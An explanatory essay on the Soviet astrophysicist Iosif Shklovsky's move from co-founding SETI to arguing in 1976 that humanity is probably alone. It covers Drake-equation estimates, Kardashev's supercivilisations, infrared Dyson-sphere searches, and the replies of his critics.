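# Iosif Shklovsky's change of mind about extraterrestrial intelligence

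## Who was Shklovsky, and what did he first believe about other civilisations?

Iosif Samuilovich Shklovsky (1916–1985) was a Soviet astrophysicist whose book *Universe, Life, Intelligence* (1962) founded the Soviet search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In 1976 he published an article arguing that humanity is probably alone in the Galaxy, and perhaps in the local group of galaxies. Many of his readers took this as a betrayal. Yuli Mentsin's 2021 account in Независимая газета is titled *«Отступничество» астрофизика Иосифа Шкловского* ("The 'Apostasy' of the Astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky").

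Shklovsky first made his name in other parts of astronomy. He grew up in Ukraine, worked at sixteen as a foreman on the Baikal–Amur railway, studied in Vladivostok and Moscow, and became the founding head of the radio astronomy department at Moscow University's Sternberg Astronomical Institute. From 1972 he ran the astrophysics department of the Institute of Space Research. His best-known result, according to *Iosif Samuilovich Shklovskii*, Sonoma State University's page on him as a Bruce Medal winner, concerns the Crab Nebula, the debris of an exploded star. The nebula gives off a smooth glow across the whole spectrum, which hot gas does not explain well. In 1953 Shklovsky proposed that electrons moving at almost the speed of light radiate as they spiral through the nebula's magnetic field. Physicists call this synchrotron radiation. Slower electrons emit radio waves by the same process,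 so one mechanism could explain both the radio emission and the visible light.

He also trained many younger scientists. In their foreword to his memoir *Эшелон* ("The Train", written in 1981–82), Nikolai Kardashev and L. S. Marochnik count ten holders of the higher Soviet doctorate among his students and several dozen of the lower degree. Kardashev was one of those students, and he is important later in this report.

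Shklovsky first speculated publicly about alien engineering in May 1959, in two newspaper interviews about Phobos, the inner moon of Mars. Phobos appeared to be spiralling slowly towards the planet. If drag in the thin upper atmosphere was the cause, the moon had to be extraordinarily light for its size. It might therefore be hollow, and if so, it might be artificial. More detailed study has since refuted the idea. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. In his memoir, Shklovsky writes that he was amusing himself when he badly needed distraction after his mother's death, but also that the Martian satellites were "not only a joke". The American astronomer Jesse Greenstein (1992), reviewing the memoir, described a fertile, freely roving mind that also made many mistakes.

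### From a magazine article to a book with two authors

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison published a paper in *Nature* on the possibility of interstellar radio communication. Gindilis and Gurvits (2019), in *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*, call it the trigger for SETI research around the world. They cite another cause within the USSR, where scientists and the public had followed anything connected with space since Sputnik. Shklovsky was the first in the USSR to respond. In 1960 the popular science magazine *Priroda* published his long article on whether it is possible to communicate with intelligent beings on other planets, and he based the book on it.

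By his own account, Shklovsky used a deadline to get his book past the censor. In October 1961 Mstislav Keldysh, the President of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, asked a meeting of space scientists for monographs to mark the fifth anniversary of Sputnik a year later. Shklovsky offered one on intelligent life in the universe. He expected that none of his colleagues would finish anything in nine months, and that the publisher, with nothing else to print and a fixed date to meet, would rush his manuscript past Glavlit, the state censor. He wanted to speculate freely about the far future and to attack Alexander Oparin's theory of the origin of life. Oparin was an ally of Trofim Lysenko, who was still powerful and under whose influence molecular biology was a half-legal subject. The book appeared in December 1962, and all 50,000 copies sold within hours. Shklovsky sent Oparin a polite letter,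 which Oparin returned torn into small pieces. Shklovsky was a raconteur, but Gindilis and Gurvits confirm both the anniversary and Keldysh's enthusiastic support.

The chapters ran from astronomy through molecular biology, which Shklovsky found very hard to write, to futurology in the spirit of the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. One calculation, for example, generously estimated that everything humans have ever written, including receipts, would fit into 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. A radio transmitter with a bandwidth of 100 megahertz, sending roughly one digit per hertz each second, would need 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about four months, to transmit it all. Distance would therefore make a conversation between stars slow, but the amount of information a civilisation had to send would not be an obstacle.

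Foreign publishers soon asked for translations, but Soviet administrative rules stood in the way. According to Gindilis and Gurvits, Shklovsky and the young American astronomer Carl Sagan got around the rules by publishing the English edition as a joint work, because the severe restrictions on direct translations of Soviet books did not apply to a book with a foreign co-author. Shklovsky and Sagan gave simpler accounts. In the preface, quoted on the French readers' site Babelio, Sagan says that he wrote to ask for permission to translate the book, and that Shklovsky agreed and invited him to add whatever he saw fit. Shklovsky remembers asking for additions because biology was not his field, and then receiving in 1966 a thick, luxurious volume with both names in gold on the cover. These accounts are compatible with that of Gindilis and Gurvits, because the invitation could also have served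 as a legal device, and Sagan could hardly have explained in a 1966 preface how to get around Soviet rules. Shklovskii and Sagan (1966) openly presented *Intelligent life in the universe* as "a translation, extension, and revision" of the Russian original, with Paula Fern as the authorised translator.

Sagan and Shklovsky agreed that Sagan's additions roughly doubled the length of the book. Sagan left Shklovsky's text unchanged and insisted on marking his own passages, with asterisks as Shklovsky remembered it. The effect could be comic when a paragraph of Shklovsky's invoked dialectical materialism and a marked paragraph of Sagan's followed it with a quite different philosophy. Shklovsky came to see the marks as a great service, because without them he would have had to answer to the Soviet ideological authorities for everything Sagan wrote. But the marks did not completely separate the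 two men's thinking, because Sagan had sent much of his new material to Moscow for comment and Shklovsky had sent new material of his own for inclusion.

Shklovsky and Sagan did all this by post. The Los Angeles Times obituary *I. S. Shklovskii, Noted Soviet Space Scientist* describes a letter in which Shklovsky compared the odds of their meeting with the odds of a visit from an extraterrestrial cosmonaut. They met in New York soon after publication, and Sagan told him that he was now confident of finding extraterrestrial intelligence.

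### The estimate of 1966

The book concludes, in an extract on Babelio, that the Galaxy today contains perhaps 50,000 to one million civilisations "substantially in advance of our own". The average distance between them would be a few hundred to about a thousand light years.

This estimate is very probably Sagan's. The extract carries no mark of authorship, but its definition of what to count and its upper figure both match a paper that Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, had published three years earlier. There he followed a method due mainly to the radio astronomer Frank Drake, which multiplies seven factors:

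N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

| Factor | Meaning | Value | Sagan's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R\* | Stars formed per year, averaged over the Galaxy's life | 10 | About 10<sup>11</sup> stars in about 10<sup>10</sup> years |
| f<sub>p</sub> | Share of stars with planets | 1 | Nearly all stars rotate slowly, as if their spin had passed to a surrounding disc that then formed planets |
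| n<sub>e</sub> | Planets per system suited to the origin of life | 1 | Two in the solar system (Earth and Mars), halved to leave out double and multiple stars |
| f<sub>l</sub> | Share of those planets on which life arises | 1 | Life began early on Earth, and the chemistry seemed bound to produce it |
| f<sub>i</sub> | Share of living planets that produce intelligence with the ability to handle things | 0.1 | Selection favours it, but on Earth it came once and late |
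| f<sub>c</sub> | Share of those that produce a technical civilisation | 0.1 | The same reasoning again |
| L | Mean lifetime of such a civilisation | 10<sup>7</sup> years | At least a few per cent survive for 10<sup>8</sup> years or more |

The first six factors multiply to 0.1, so N is a tenth of a civilisation's lifetime in years. A lifetime of ten million years gives one million civilisations, or one for every hundred thousand stars.

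The estimate depends almost entirely on L, the mean lifetime of a communicating civilisation, as Sagan acknowledged. If civilisations destroy themselves within a century of learning to communicate, the same calculation gives fewer than ten in the Galaxy. If they all last a hundred million years, it gives more than ten million. Sagan had no example of a completed lifetime, and chose his value partly in reply to the very pessimistic estimates of the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. With the other factors unchanged, the book's lower figure of 50,000 civilisations would correspond to a mean lifetime of half a million years. Only the rate of star formation rested on anything like a count. Sagan based the biological factors on Earth, the only known inhabited planet, and on optimism about life on Mars.

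So the figure of a million should not be attributed to Shklovsky, although his name is on the book that contained it. Sagan described the two of them as "cautious optimists", and Shklovsky was indeed cautious. In the magazine *Soviet Life* in September 1965, he listed crises that might destroy a developing civilisation. The first was thermonuclear war, and the others included genetic danger, overproduction of information, degeneration caused by excessive specialisation, and the creation of artificial intelligent beings. Each of these bears on L. He seems to have shared Sagan's picture of a well-populated Galaxy but worried more about how long its civilisations last.

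### Kardashev's supercivilisations

The boldest ideas in Moscow came from Kardashev, whom Shklovsky had drawn into the subject. In a 1964 paper on the transmission of information by extraterrestrial civilisations, Kardashev classified them by the power they use. Ćirković (2015), in a review of the scheme, quotes the original figures in ergs per second, converted here to watts. A type I civilisation uses about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts, which was close to humanity's consumption at the time, though later writers have usually redefined it as a civilisation that commands the energy resources of its planet. Type II uses about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, the output of a star like the Sun, and type III about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> watts, the output of a galaxy. Writers on the subject call types II and III supercivilisations.

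Kardashev's example of type II was the Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A civilisation that wanted all of its star's energy could surround the star with a shell or swarm of collectors. It would have to shed the energy as heat after using it, so a distant observer would see an object dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. This is astroengineering, construction on such a large scale that inhabitants of other stars could notice it even if the builders didn't want them to.

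Ćirković stresses that the purpose of the whole scheme was detectability. Kardashev reasoned that unless humanity is unique in the universe, the radio equipment of the 1960s was already good enough to make contact a realistic prospect. He found it very hard to believe that only one star out of 10<sup>11</sup> in the Galaxy had produced a civilisation, and harder still to extend that to the 10<sup>10</sup> observable galaxies. He left the question to experiment. In 1964 this reasoning was a reason to start looking, but it also implied a prediction, and Shklovsky would later judge the reasoning by it.

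Kardashev's paper had singled out two radio sources, CTA 21 and CTA 102, as possible artificial sources because they were compact and their emission peaked near one gigahertz, close to the frequency he thought best for interstellar communication. Almost at once, Gennady Sholomitsky, who worked in Shklovsky's department, found that CTA 102 varied in brightness, which Kardashev had treated as a sign of an artificial source. On 13 April 1965, after a telegram from the Soviet news agency TASS, dozens of correspondents from the world's press came to the Sternberg Institute. Shklovsky recalled that he spoke for the sceptics. The record partly supports him, since Gindilis and Gurvits report that he drafted the short, balanced summary that *Pravda* printed the next day. CTA 102 soon proved to be a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy. Several observatories failed to confirm its variability,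 which was confirmed only in 1972. Sholomitsky had made a real discovery about quasars, because a source cannot vary much faster than light can cross it, so the variation showed how small the emitting region was.

### The meetings at Byurakan

Two conferences at the Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory in Armenia turned this enthusiasm into a research programme. The first was a Soviet meeting in May 1964 (Shklovsky's memoir wrongly dates it to October). Kardashev proposed it, and he and Shklovsky followed the observatory's director, Viktor Ambartsumian, to a sanatorium in Crimea to win him over. They also agreed to keep the press out because they feared the meeting would become a spectacle. Following a conference resolution, the Academy's radio astronomy council set up a section for the search for extraterrestrial civilisations. Within a few years, a group in Gorky under Vsevolod Troitsky was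 listening for signals from eleven nearby Sun-like stars and the Andromeda galaxy.

The second, in September 1971, was the first joint Soviet-American conference on communication with extraterrestrial intelligence, or CETI, as the field was then called. Drake, Dyson, Morrison and Sagan attended, along with Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Shklovsky helped organise it and pressed for historians and anthropologists to be included. He says Kardashev regarded only astronomers and radio physicists as serious people. In his memoir, Shklovsky calls Kardashev's outlook "adolescent optimism" and claims to have thought from the start that the problem needed the humanities and biology as much as radio engineering. He wrote this after he had changed his mind, so it is weak evidence of what he felt in the 1960s.

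Shklovsky's toast at the closing banquet on Lake Sevan is better evidence. During the conference, Sagan had defended using "subjective probability", a number that expresses a degree of belief when there are no frequencies to count, to fill in Drake's formula. Bernard Oliver, a vice-president of Hewlett-Packard, had lost his suitcase on the way to Armenia, and it turned up on the last day. Shklovsky, as acting toastmaster, reminded the guests that the day before they would all have put the subjective probability of this at zero. He then proposed a toast to the similar banquet that must be going on somewhere far beyond Tau Ceti, and told them that the probability of that was not so small either.

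## Why did Shklovsky come to think that humanity may be alone?

Shklovsky announced his change of mind in October 1975, four years after his toast on Lake Sevan. He did so at a school-seminar on CETI at the Special Astrophysical Observatory, near the village of Zelenchukskaya in the North Caucasus. Yu. Kukharenko (1976), who took part, described the meeting in *Школа-семинар по проблеме CETI* ("School-Seminar on the CETI Problem"). The group flew in on 15 October and heard 24 talks. The speakers said little about the probabilities of planets, life and intelligence, which had been the main topics at Byurakan in 1971, and preferred practical matters, such as how to find planets around the nearest stars.

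Shklovsky argued that the more astronomers learn, the further away our possible neighbours seem to be. For example, astronomers had found that double and multiple stars were much more common than they had recently believed, which left fewer stars that might have a civilisation. He concluded that we are apparently alone in the part of the Universe we can study. Kukharenko thought this position correct and even unshakeable, since humanity is the only civilisation we know of, but found it strange to hear "We are alone!" from Shklovsky, who had written *Universe, Life, Intelligence*.

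In their foreword to Shklovsky's memoir, Kardashev and Marochnik attribute the change to the absence of artificial signals. In 1962 the great successes of astronomy had seemed certain to lead to their discovery, but none were found, and Shklovsky was not afraid to refute himself. This can't be the whole explanation, because by 1975 Troitsky's group and others had listened to very little of the sky. Shklovsky did argue from radio silence. Mentsin reports that he thought existing radio telescopes could already pick up artificial signals from several hundred light years away. But the 1966 book had put the average distance between civilisations at a few hundred to about a thousand light years, so silence within a few hundred was hardly surprising, and he needed evidence that reached much further.

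### The article of 1976

Shklovsky published the full argument in 1976 as "On the possible uniqueness of intelligent life in the Universe", in the philosophy journal *Voprosy Filosofii*. Lev Mukhin, who had also spoken at Zelenchukskaya, summarised and criticised it in a popular book on planets and life. Together, Mukhin (1980), in *Planety i zhiznj*, and Mentsin give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

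1. Places where life can arise are much rarer than astronomers used to think, partly because so many stars are double or multiple.
2. If there were many technological civilisations, at least some of them would keep growing and spread through space.
3. Their growth would soon produce "cosmic miracles", Shklovsky's name for phenomena that only the activity of a very advanced civilisation could explain.
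4. Astronomers have not seen any cosmic miracles.
5. So we are probably alone.

In the conclusion that Mentsin quotes, Shklovsky wrote that we are alone at least in our Galaxy or even in the local system of galaxies, if not in the whole Universe. The local system contains the Milky Way, the Andromeda galaxy and their smaller neighbours. He wrote that the evidence supported solitude considerably better than it supported the traditional picture of many inhabited worlds, but he did not say that he had proved it.

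We can be more confident about nearby galaxies than about distant ones because their light reaches us sooner. Light from Andromeda takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, which is a short time in the life of a galaxy. We see the most distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and if a civilisation had transformed one of them since then, we could not yet know.

### Are habitable places rare?

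A second star can disturb the disc of gas and dust from which planets form, or throw planets out of their orbits, so the abundance of double stars was a reasonable but small worry in 1975. Sagan had already halved his estimate of suitable planets to allow for double and multiple stars. Even if only one star in ten were single, his estimate of a million civilisations in the Galaxy would fall only to 200,000.

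Shklovsky also believed that planetary systems were rare. And because nobody had explained how life began, he took the probability of life arising to be vanishingly small. Mukhin, who worked on the origin of life, objected that molecular biology was only 25 years old and could hardly have solved one of the greatest riddles of nature already. He thought it wrong to base a conclusion on our present ignorance. His logic was right, because if we don't know how life began, we don't know that it was improbable. But the same ignorance undermines Sagan's assumption that life arises on every suitable planet. If it arises on one in a million, and Sagan's other figures are correct, there is one civilisation in the Galaxy.

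Astronomers have since shown that Shklovsky was wrong about planets. In *Проблема SETI* ("The SETI Problem"), Panov (2020) reports that the online exoplanet catalogue listed 4,214 known planets in 3,123 systems on 15 March 2020, and that 688 of those systems had more than one planet. NASA's count of confirmed planets passed 6,000 in September 2025. Panov's lecture also describes TRAPPIST-1, a dim red star 39.5 light years away with seven Earth-like planets. At least three of them are in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. Using results from the Kepler space telescope, Erik Petigura, Andrew Howard and Geoffrey Marcy estimated in 2013 that about a fifth of Sun-like stars have a planet of one to two Earth radii in that zone. They defined the zone generously, and the share varies with the definition, but such planets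 aren't rare under any of the usual ones.

Double stars have planets too. Some planets orbit one star of a widely separated pair, and others orbit both stars of a close pair, like Kepler-16b, whose discovery was announced in 2011. Shklovsky's worry was partly justified, because planets do seem to be scarcer where the companion star is within about fifty times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But this removes only a fraction of the candidates, and his argument needed to reduce their number by orders of magnitude.

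None of this refutes his conclusion. A planet in a habitable zone may still be lifeless, and the probability of life arising is almost as uncertain as it was in 1976. The abundance of planets may make the rest of his argument more interesting. Ćirković points out that some Earth-like planets are billions of years older than ours. If many civilisations arose there, they have had plenty of time to build something we could see.

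### Would some civilisations keep growing?

According to Mukhin, Shklovsky used the term "unlimited expansion" to mean the unlimited use of natural resources, the destruction of the environment, unlimited population growth and the settlement of new planetary systems. Mukhin illustrates it with the plans of the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who proposed building huge rotating space stations from lunar and asteroid material. O'Neill expected the first colonies, for 500 to 1,000 people, between 1990 and 2015, at a cost of about 60 billion dollars. He thought humanity would need 2,500 years to settle the solar system and 250,000 years to occupy the Galaxy.

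Nobody has built such a colony, and the figure for the Galaxy is very optimistic. The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so settlers would have to advance at about 40% of the speed of light on average, including stops. But Shklovsky's argument would still work if expansion were far slower and most civilisations stayed at home, as long as some expanded.

If the Galaxy had produced a million civilisations, and each independently had one chance in 100,000 of becoming a supercivilisation, we would expect ten supercivilisations, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 22,000. So if we see none, a million civilisations looks very unlikely on these odds. But if the Galaxy had produced only fifty civilisations, the probability of no supercivilisation would be 99.95%, and we would learn almost nothing from seeing none. The absence of cosmic miracles is therefore much better evidence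 against a crowded Galaxy than evidence that we are alone. To conclude that we are alone, rather than one of a few civilisations, Shklovsky had to rely on the rarity of life, the weakest part of his case.

The calculation also assumes that civilisations are independent of each other. If something stops all of them from growing, the sky could look as empty with a million civilisations as with one.

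### How quickly would growth become visible?

Kardashev's figures for the three types of civilisation make it possible to work this out. If power use grows by a constant share g each year, it takes ln(P/P<sub>0</sub>) / ln(1 + g) years to rise from P<sub>0</sub> to P. Here P<sub>0</sub> is 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts, roughly humanity's consumption in 1964.

| Growth per year | Time to reach the Sun's output (4 × 10<sup>26</sup> W) | Time to reach the Galaxy's output (4 × 10<sup>37</sup> W) |
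|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32,000 years | 58,000 years |
| 1% | 3,200 years | 5,800 years |
| 3% | 1,100 years | 1,900 years |

One per cent is modest by recent standards. Ćirković puts human power use in 2012 at 1.77 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. If that figure is comparable with Kardashev's, power use grew by about 3% a year after Kardashev's paper.

The times in the last column are physically impossible. A civilisation can't use the light of stars it hasn't reached, and nothing travels faster than light. Even if its ships had left at the speed of light on the first day, after 5,800 years they would have reached only the stars within 5,800 light years, a region covering a little over 1% of the area of the Galaxy's disc. A civilisation's power use can grow exponentially until it matches the output of its own star, but after that the distance between stars limits how fast it can grow.

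Slow travel hardly weakens the argument, because the Galaxy is so old. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years. Mukhin considers a much slower probe when discussing Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel's proposal that someone deliberately sent microbes to Earth. At a thousandth of the speed of light, the probe could reach the edge of the Galaxy in about 100 million years. Crick and Orgel took the Galaxy to be 13 billion years old, so the journey would take less than 1% of that time. Even if stops along the way made settlers take ten times as long, they would still have had time to finish.

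The Moscow astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov made the same point more dramatically in a 1995 essay, which he reproduces on Русский переплет's *SUPER RATIO* page. He assumed that a civilisation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every hundred years, which is close to 1% a year. Over the Universe's age of 10<sup>10</sup> years, it would grow by a factor of e to the power of 100 million, or about 10<sup>43,000,000</sup>. The Universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> elementary particles. Lipunov concluded that the probability of a Universe without cosmic miracles is one in 10<sup>43,000,000</sup>, which is effectively zero.

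That last step is a mistake, because the number is a growth factor and its reciprocal is not a probability. Such growth is also impossible, since at this rate the civilisation would reach the limit set by the speed of light within a few thousand years. His comparison of timescales still holds. A technological civilisation changes over centuries and the Galaxy over billions of years, so if growth continues at all, we should not expect to find many civilisations in the short interval before their growth becomes visible.

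### The presumption of naturalness

Shklovsky had used the term "cosmic miracle" since 1962, according to Mukhin. By 1976 he believed that the whole body of astronomical observations ruled out any such miracle in the visible part of the Universe. This belief rested on his rule that astronomers should treat a phenomenon as natural until every natural explanation has failed. He called the rule the presumption of naturalness, by analogy with the presumption of innocence.

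He gave two examples in the article. In 1924 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested that novae, stars that suddenly flare up, were the last moments of civilisations that had mastered nuclear energy. Astronomers later found natural causes for them. When radio astronomers discovered pulsars, which flash at very regular intervals, some at first took the pulses for artificial signals. They turned out to come from rapidly spinning neutron stars, the collapsed remains of larger stars. Shklovsky had seen the same thing happen in his own department with CTA 102.

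Mukhin fully accepted the rule, but he denied that anyone could infer the absence of civilisations from such a short period of observation.

Using the rule in this argument raises a further difficulty. An astronomer who follows it will classify almost everything as natural, perhaps including a few things that are not. The rule is designed to prevent false discoveries, but it also makes true ones harder. Shklovsky therefore could not treat the resulting lack of discoveries as if he had started with no presumption. How much this matters depends on the size of the miracle. A modest structure around one star might be mistaken for dust for a very long time, but a galaxy whose inhabitants had enclosed most of its stars would be much harder to explain as natural.

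### What have infrared searches found?

In 1976 nobody had looked properly for the kind of astroengineering that Kardashev and Dyson had described. A Dyson sphere would be bright in the infrared, but the satellite IRAS made the first sensitive infrared survey of nearly the whole sky only in 1983. Shklovsky was therefore partly guessing when he said that no miracles existed.

Researchers at Moscow's Astro Space Center later picked out 98 possible Dyson spheres from the IRAS catalogue. Gindilis and Gurvits report that 40 of these matched various known astronomical objects and 58 remained unidentified. By Shklovsky's own rule, these 58 faint, unexplained infrared sources are not evidence of anything artificial.

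The most extensive search of whole galaxies is what Ćirković calls the Ĝ survey, by Jason Wright, Roger Griffith and their colleagues. They examined about 100,000 galaxies using data from WISE, a more sensitive infrared satellite that NASA launched in 2009, and published the main result in 2015. No galaxy appeared to have a civilization turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with a conversion of more than 50%, but these included objects such as Arp 220, where dust around newborn stars produces the same effect.

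This supports Shklovsky more strongly than anything he had in 1976, and it extends far beyond the local system of galaxies. But it applies only to civilisations that use a very large share of a galaxy's light. One that used 5% of it, about 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> watts or the output of billions of Suns, could still go unnoticed among the dusty galaxies.

The search within our own Galaxy has been less extensive. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues in Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University, combined WISE data with two star catalogues. From about five million objects within roughly 1,000 light years, they selected seven candidates, all small red stars with more infrared light than such stars should emit. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon found radio sources very close to three of them on the sky, and suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars supplied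 the extra infrared light. In 2025 Ren, Garrett and their colleagues published sharper radio images of the source next to one candidate, labelled G, and showed that the source was the active core of a background galaxy. That removes most of the reason to suspect a Dyson sphere there. The explanation is less certain for the four candidates without a radio source, but a similar coincidence is much more likely than a Dyson sphere.

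Five million stars are a small fraction of the Galaxy's total, but they are enough for a rough test of Sagan's estimate. He expected one civilisation for every 100,000 stars, or about fifty in this sample. If each had built a complete Dyson sphere at ordinary temperatures, the search should have produced more than seven doubtful candidates. The test is rough because the team's strict filters would have rejected some real spheres along with the dust.

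### Cold spheres and civilisations that stop

A civilisation might grow and still escape these searches, but not through efficiency alone. Efficient machines do more with each unit of energy, yet nearly all of it still becomes heat. A sphere that absorbs a star's whole output has to give off the same amount of energy unless its builders store it or beam it away.

But they could make the sphere colder by making it larger. A sphere at 300 kelvin (27 °C) around a star like the Sun would have a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun and would shine most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, which WISE could detect. At 30 kelvin, the radius would be a hundred times greater and the radiation would peak near 100 micrometres, far beyond WISE's limit of about 22 micrometres. If civilisations build like this, Shklovsky can't infer from the lack of infrared sources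 that nobody has reached the scale of a star.

His argument is weaker if civilisations stop growing. A civilisation that levelled off at a thousand times our present energy consumption would use about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output. No infrared survey could pick out so little heat next to a star. Wright's and Suazo's teams would have obtained the same results even if the Galaxy contained a million such civilisations. In that case Shklovsky would be wrong to conclude that humanity is alone, even though he would be right that there are no supercivilisations. Troitsky thought that growth in energy use had to stop well short of a star's output. Kardashev continued to believe in supercivilisations but doubted that they would spread without limit.

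## How did his critics answer, and where did Shklovsky end up?

Shklovsky had told people who were planning searches that we are alone. Kukharenko, who reported on the Zelenchukskaya meeting for the popular science magazine *Znanie–Sila* ("Knowledge Is Power"), writes that Troitsky opened it by citing a bibliography of 299 works on CETI and related fields from just 1973–75. The cosmonaut Konstantin Feoktistov proposed looking for beacons that a civilisation might have sent beyond its own territory. The film-maker Pavel Klushantsev admitted that years of fruitless work had made people sceptical, but said that nobody should expect signals tomorrow or in five years. Kukharenko was surprised by Shklovsky rather than angry with him.

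The account of an angry reaction comes from Mentsin, who wrote 45 years after the 1976 article. He says many people accused Shklovsky of disbelief in progress, of obscurantism, and of betraying the ideas for which Giordano Bruno had died. It made matters worse that Shklovsky had written the book that enthusiasts treated as their Bible. Mentsin works at Shklovsky's old institute, the Sternberg Institute, and may well be passing on what older colleagues told him, but he names none of the accusers. Kardashev and Mukhin, who published their criticism within a few years of the article, argued about astronomy, biology and what civilisations need.

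There is no good evidence of official pressure over the 1976 article either. *Voprosy Filosofii*, a journal of the Academy of Sciences, published it and later two replies. In his memoir, Shklovsky writes frankly about how he got around the censor in 1962, but he mentions no trouble over the 1976 article in the chapter on extraterrestrial civilisations. Neither Mentsin nor Gindilis and Gurvits report any.

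The charge about Bruno was unfair. As Mentsin points out, ancient and medieval philosophers had discussed other worlds freely, and the Inquisition executed Bruno for attacking Christianity. Bruno's contribution was to place the other worlds in the same space as ours, among the visible stars. That made finding them a practical problem, like finding new continents. Shklovsky accepted this picture completely, but he thought astronomers had looked and found nobody.

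The charge that Shklovsky didn't believe in progress was even odder, because his 1976 argument depends on progress. He expected at least some civilisations to grow until they transformed their surroundings. Critics who wanted a populated Galaxy had to explain why this growth stops or why we can't see it, so some of them had to assume less progress than he did.

### Must a civilisation expand?

Kardashev answered in *Voprosy Filosofii* in 1977 with an article on search strategy. In *Strategies of Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, written in English, he took up Shklovsky's remark that it is strange that a supercivilisation's "blast wave of intelligence" has not engulfed the whole Universe.

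In his reply, Kardashev defines a civilisation as a highly stable state of matter that gathers information, analyses it abstractly, and uses it to obtain qualitatively new information about its surroundings and itself. Such a civilisation needs new knowledge, above all new laws of nature, more than it needs territory. It has little reason to spread if the Universe is much the same everywhere. Spreading would also slow it down, because messages between its parts can't travel faster than light. Two distant civilisations would do better to merge, which would leave fewer civilisations occupying less space. Gindilis and Gurvits call this the hypothesis of "urbanisation". Kardashev's civilisations would study elementary particles, send expeditions to places such as the centre of the Galaxy, and perhaps look for passages into other spaces through charged black holes.

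The delay is a real problem for a civilisation spread across the whole Galaxy, which could wait 100,000 years for news from its far side. But it matters only to those who want to remain one civilisation. Settlers who leave for good don't need to stay in touch, and Shklovsky's argument required only a few such groups. Even if a civilisation learned nothing new at another star, it would still have a reason to expand, because the star would supply another 10<sup>26</sup> watts or so, and Kardashev himself expected the research to take a great deal of energy.

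He also expected this energy to be detectable. But a very efficient civilisation would release its waste heat at close to the temperature of its surroundings, so its radiation would be about as intense as the background. A sphere of radius R at temperature T radiates a power of 4πR<sup>2</sup>σT<sup>4</sup>, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of the radiation that fills space, a type II civilisation would need a radius of about 0.28 light years to radiate its waste heat. A message could cross it in under seven months. A type III civilisation would need a radius of about 88,000 light years, making it larger than the Galaxy's disc.

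So Kardashev's reply works much better for civilisations with the power of a star than for those with the power of a galaxy. A type III civilisation could not be both compact and cold, because a compact one would be warm and therefore bright in the infrared.

### Limits on energy

Gindilis and Gurvits report that Troitsky studied beacons broadcasting in all directions and concluded that a civilisation must limit its energy use to keep the surroundings of its star habitable. This limit ruled out transmitters with the power of a type II or III civilisation.

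A transmitter as powerful as the Sun, placed as far from a planet as the Sun is, would give the planet as much energy as sunlight does. To keep this added energy below 1% of sunlight, the builders would have to put the transmitter ten times farther away. A transmitter as powerful as a galaxy would have to be about 50 light years from every inhabited planet to stay below the same limit.

Ordinary waste heat would become a problem much earlier. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, and releasing another 1% of that as heat would eventually warm the planet by a degree or two. Energy use growing 3% a year from Kardashev's 1964 figure would reach that level in a little under 200 years.

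This is the most promising of the replies, because a physical limit could stop every civilisation. But Troitsky's limit applies to energy released near a habitat. A civilisation could move its industry away from its planet, or put collectors in orbits where they catch only light that would have missed the planet. It could then use far more power without heating the planet. Troitsky would have had to show that no civilisation ever does this.

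In 1981 he added the hypothesis that life arose throughout the Universe in a single episode. In Drake's formula, new civilisations keep replacing those that die, so the number stays constant, but after a single episode the replacements would eventually run out. If a million civilisations appeared evenly over two billion years and each lasted ten million years, about 5,000 would exist at most times during that period, and none after the last had died.

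If life began everywhere at once, as Troitsky proposed, civilisations on older planets would not have a head start of billions of years. But a much smaller head start would still give a civilisation time to cross the Galaxy. Evolution took roughly four billion years to produce technology on Earth. If it ran 1% faster somewhere else, the civilisation there would be 40 million years ahead of us, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy forty times in that period. The hypothesis also needs a cause that could start life simultaneously across the Galaxy, and it offers little hope of finding other civilisations, because any that exists late enough would be alone.

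### How thoroughly had anyone looked?

In 1979 Troitsky and the radio engineers Pyotr Makovetsky and Nikolai Petrovich replied in *Voprosy Filosofii* with "The problem of extraterrestrial civilisations – the problem of search" (Gindilis and Gurvits's translation). The three men's research shows how many kinds of search were possible.

In the early 1970s Troitsky's group looked for short radio pulses at five wavelengths between 3 and 50 centimetres. They used widely separated stations, from the Murmansk region to the Far East, because local interference would reach only one of them. Kardashev's group ran a similar search and put receivers on the Mars-7 spacecraft. They picked up the Sun and artificial satellites.

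Makovetsky tried to guess the frequency and the date. Hydrogen gas in space emits radio waves at 1,420 megahertz, a frequency that every radio astronomer should know. He suggested listening at that frequency multiplied or divided by π, which gives about 4,462 and 452 megahertz. For the date, he proposed that civilisations might use an exploding star as a shared clock. If someone sends a signal on seeing a nova, we receive it d(1 − cos θ) years after we see the same nova, where d is the sender's distance in light years and θ is the angle between the sender and the nova in our sky. (This holds if the nova is much farther away than the sender.)

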